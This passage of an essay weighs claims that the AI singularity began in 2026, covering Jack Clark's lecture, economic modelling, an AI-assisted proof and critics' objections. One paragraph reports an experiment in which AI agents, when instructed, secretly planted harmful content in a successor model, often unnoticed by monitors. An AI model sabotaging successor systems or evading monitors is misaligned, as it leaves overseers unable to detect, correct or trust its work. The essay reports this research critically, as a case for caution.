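Clark used the extreme scenario, in which the share of work done with AI grows more than twentyfold in three and a half years. AI also more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, does 90% of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, this scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

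Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* gives the output as $44.4 trillion, 32.4 per cent more than without AI. This implies an output of about $33.5 trillion without AI, a difference of about $11 trillion.

Clark said that such growth would need new inventions and industries, which AI scientists would supply. But in the model, nearly all the growth to $44 trillion comes from machines doing existing office work, and hardly any comes from new ideas, as the last row of the table shows. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks slow research down, and they leave out some of the ways automation and research speed each other up. They say that their model can't produce a singularity and that its figure for innovation is probably too low. The scenario is therefore compatible with Clark's argument about science but doesn't support it.

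The published lecture also leaves out who would lose. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Wages in office and professional jobs fall 11.5 per cent below what they would have been without AI, while other wages rise. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the losses of office and professional workers would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of output, which they say would be unprecedented. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, had raised the problem the day before the lecture, on a panel that included Clark. He said that a country without a system to help the losers gets a backlash, according to KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026).

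The model may be too optimistic even about total output. Fortune (2026) notes that the model counts only what the economy can produce. If many people lose their incomes, they will buy less, and companies may not be able to sell everything they could produce. But the model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could add to growth.

Clark seems to doubt one of the main assumptions. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), a month before the lecture, he expected AI to keep developing very fast but to spread with more difficulty. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 per cent, much closer to the substantial scenario. The median answers in Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 American adults also led to roughly that scenario.

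### What Clark asked governments to do

Clark said he had told governments for ten years to build power stations and data centres, and few had listened. He now wanted them to build laboratories, scientific instruments and robots as well, so that machines could test their ideas in the physical world. Countries that supply raw materials could also build testing facilities. He wanted governments to help put discoveries to use faster, because thousands of new drugs would be little help if doctors could test only a handful.

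He imagined the world's roughly ten million scientists directing a billion virtual ones, or a hundred each. A scientist who did nothing else in a forty-hour week would have 24 minutes for each virtual scientist. If there were ten billion of them, that would fall to 2.4 minutes.

This makes Clark's other requests harder to meet. He wanted the strictest human oversight for AI in biology and great care with AI that does AI research, since otherwise "we could lose control of the technology". His newsletter later described an experiment by the company Scale AI that shows why such care is needed. Researchers told AI agents to build part of a successor model and secretly plant something harmful in it. The agents succeeded in planting it in 135 of 374 attempts, and monitors missed many of the attacks. The result doesn't show whether the agents would choose to do this without being told.

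Clark asked governments and companies to show restraint and to "pace or otherwise control" the technology. He did not say which rules he wanted or who should enforce them. On the panel the day before, he had said the toys he bought his children were more strictly regulated than the superintelligence he worked on. He said yes when asked whether the countries that produce AI should regulate it, according to The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*. He also wanted other companies to let outside evaluators review their data, as Anthropic had.

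Clark called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but the title doesn't fit his advice. Nothing inside a black hole's event horizon can turn back, and his advice makes sense only if people can still slow down.

### The proof that prompted Musk's welcome

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. The papers dealt with more than 370 open problems. Kahn found that mathematicians were shaken. Some grieved for the discoveries people would no longer make, while others expected to spend months or years working out what the proofs meant.

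On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Two days later Musk wrote: "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence in the post. But he was replying to a joke about the hypothesis, and the day before he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence. The word "superintelligence" suggests machines beyond the human level, as in Vinge's version, but he did not mention a loop or the limits of prediction.

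These results are good evidence for the singularity in Clark's sense, because machines produced important mathematics faster than people could absorb it. This also comes close to Vinge's idea that people would lose their understanding of events. But mathematicians were struggling to follow work that machines had already done, whereas a prediction horizon is a limit on foreseeing what happens next.

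Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. Clark's newsletter describes a less favourable case, in which a researcher and a team of AI agents designed a new magnetic material for semiconductors. The agents then simulated how its atoms would behave and found that their orderly pattern broke down at about 680 °C. Making this kind of material takes 900 to 1,300 °C, so the new one may never exist in a useful form. Machines can propose such materials much faster, but people still have to make them in a laboratory.

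An intelligence explosion depends on whether the same abilities improve AI, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the next model any better. METR's measurements of research at Anthropic are better evidence of how close machines are to doing AI research alone. So is FrontierML, a test in which agents can spend up to $200 on computing and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. With $200, a human researcher raised the average score by 66 points and the best model raised it by 59. The model did slightly better with $200 than the human did with $10.

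### The objections, and what the autumn changed

Marcus had gone through the possible meanings of "singularity" one by one in July. He argued that technology had not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off, and he thought greed was the main reason they didn't. He also said that nobody had merged with machines and that people could still look ahead. He found it "laughable" to think that Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, already existed. By his count, AI could do no more than two of the ten tasks he had once listed as tests.

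Events that autumn supported Marcus's view on control. OpenAI paused training for eleven days in September, which would have been impossible if nobody could stop the process. His confidence about Good's machine now looks less justified. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a machine surpasses people at everything, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss. Marcus also pointed to companies that were hiring people again after announcing that AI would replace them. That is a fair reply to promises about jobs but weak evidence about AI research, which could speed up in a few laboratories while shops and banks were still hiring.

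*Business Insider* asked several researchers about Altman's claim. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said he didn't believe the threshold had been reached and doubted that Altman believed it either. He pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. METR's findings make that date look less distant, but AI that contributes a lot to research is not the same as AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable".

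Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The autumn's results were more rapid progress, so they did not contradict him. His point also applies to another often cited piece of evidence, that Anthropic's leading models used to come out more than a year apart and now appear about every sixty days. Shivam notes that companies choose their version numbers partly for marketing.

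Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a very large black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought today's systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* he compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Producing a proof, however difficult, doesn't show that a system can learn continually. Some companies are working on this ability. Two Stanford professors, for example, have raised $110 million for Noeri, a start-up that wants models to keep learning while people use them.

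Bostrom's comparison is as much a problem for people who say the singularity has begun as for those who deny it, because neither group could feel themselves cross the horizon. A traveller who knew the black hole's mass could still calculate where the horizon was. The equivalent figure for AI is how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which outsiders don't know.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. They say that there is "no single ladder" for both to climb, and that people imagine a mind because the systems talk like us. Results from the autumn fit their first point well. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test described in Clark's newsletter, has questions about pictures and videos, such as whether more books would fit into a bookcase. People scored 93 per cent and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 54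 per cent, in the same season in which AI was settling famous conjectures. But in Chalmers's broader version of the argument, an intelligence explosion can happen without a single scale of intelligence, as long as some ability improves itself.

The same reply works against part of what Yann LeCun wrote. LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, answered Musk's November post by saying that superintelligence had apparently arrived before fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. He added that robots could not match an untrained eight-year-old. A machine could redesign AI without being able to drive, but LeCun's reply is a good answer to the word "superintelligence", and no proof has weakened it. The driving example also suited Musk, whose car company, Tesla, has been promising full self-driving for years.

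Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. That is still true as far as anyone knows, but Good's argument doesn't require machines to want anything, because a person can tell them to build a better machine.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious AI as speculative and "made up". In March he had said that AGI had effectively arrived. Both statements can be true, since machines could reach the human level without starting a runaway loop of self-improvement, but the claim about AGI is surprisingly large for someone who dismisses other ideas as speculative.

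Of the researchers whose answers Shivam reports, only James Barrat agreed with Altman. Altman had described the singularity as wonderful news, but Barrat agreed because he thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already "slipped from our control".

### Who benefits from saying so

Most of the people making the claim have something to gain from it. Stripe's letter also announced its largest acquisition, the AI company OpenRouter, and the founders treated the singularity as a reason to stay privately owned. Altman and Clark help run companies that sell AI, and the laboratories Clark wants governments to build would need a lot of it. Clark openly calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it.

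Commercial interest can also give company leaders a reason to play down the singularity. Huang profits from the AI boom as much as anyone, and a chipmaker has good reason to prefer that governments don't think AI is out of control. Musk's post in November praised a competitor's model. It is better to judge these statements by their evidence than by the speaker's commercial interest.

People who want opposite policies can use the claim that the singularity has begun. If it is true, measures to slow or pause AI development are urgent. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI down, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could keep up. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In September, Anthropic proposed that the leading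 companies find a coordinated way to pause.

Altman drew a more optimistic conclusion and criticised other companies' "quite terrifying" visions. At the meetings in Bangkok, Erin Browne of the US Treasury complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should pay more attention to opportunities such as AI. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", and Browne said it was discussing with other members whether an official IMF statement should use the term. If the term covers every AI system, Musk's announcement is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

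Much of the press was amused. Gizmodo hoped the money flowing through Stripe was not the only measure of technological progress, and TechSpot concluded that this singularity was "all about money". Kahn was more sympathetic and thought something did seem to be happening, whatever people called it.

People who repeated these claims tended to drop the speakers' qualifications, which helped the story spread. A week after Altman's essay, Fortune (2025) summarised him as saying that humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself, though he had claimed only a "larval" version of this. In February, Patrick Collison said there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on early 2026 as the singularity's first quarter, according to CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*. Gizmodo reported that he thinks they will. Kahn quotes the Stripe letter as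 announcing that the world "had entered the singularity", but leaves out the founders' admission that they had decided on the date themselves. Conspiracy writers treated Musk's and Altman's posts as confessions and were even less interested in the qualifications.
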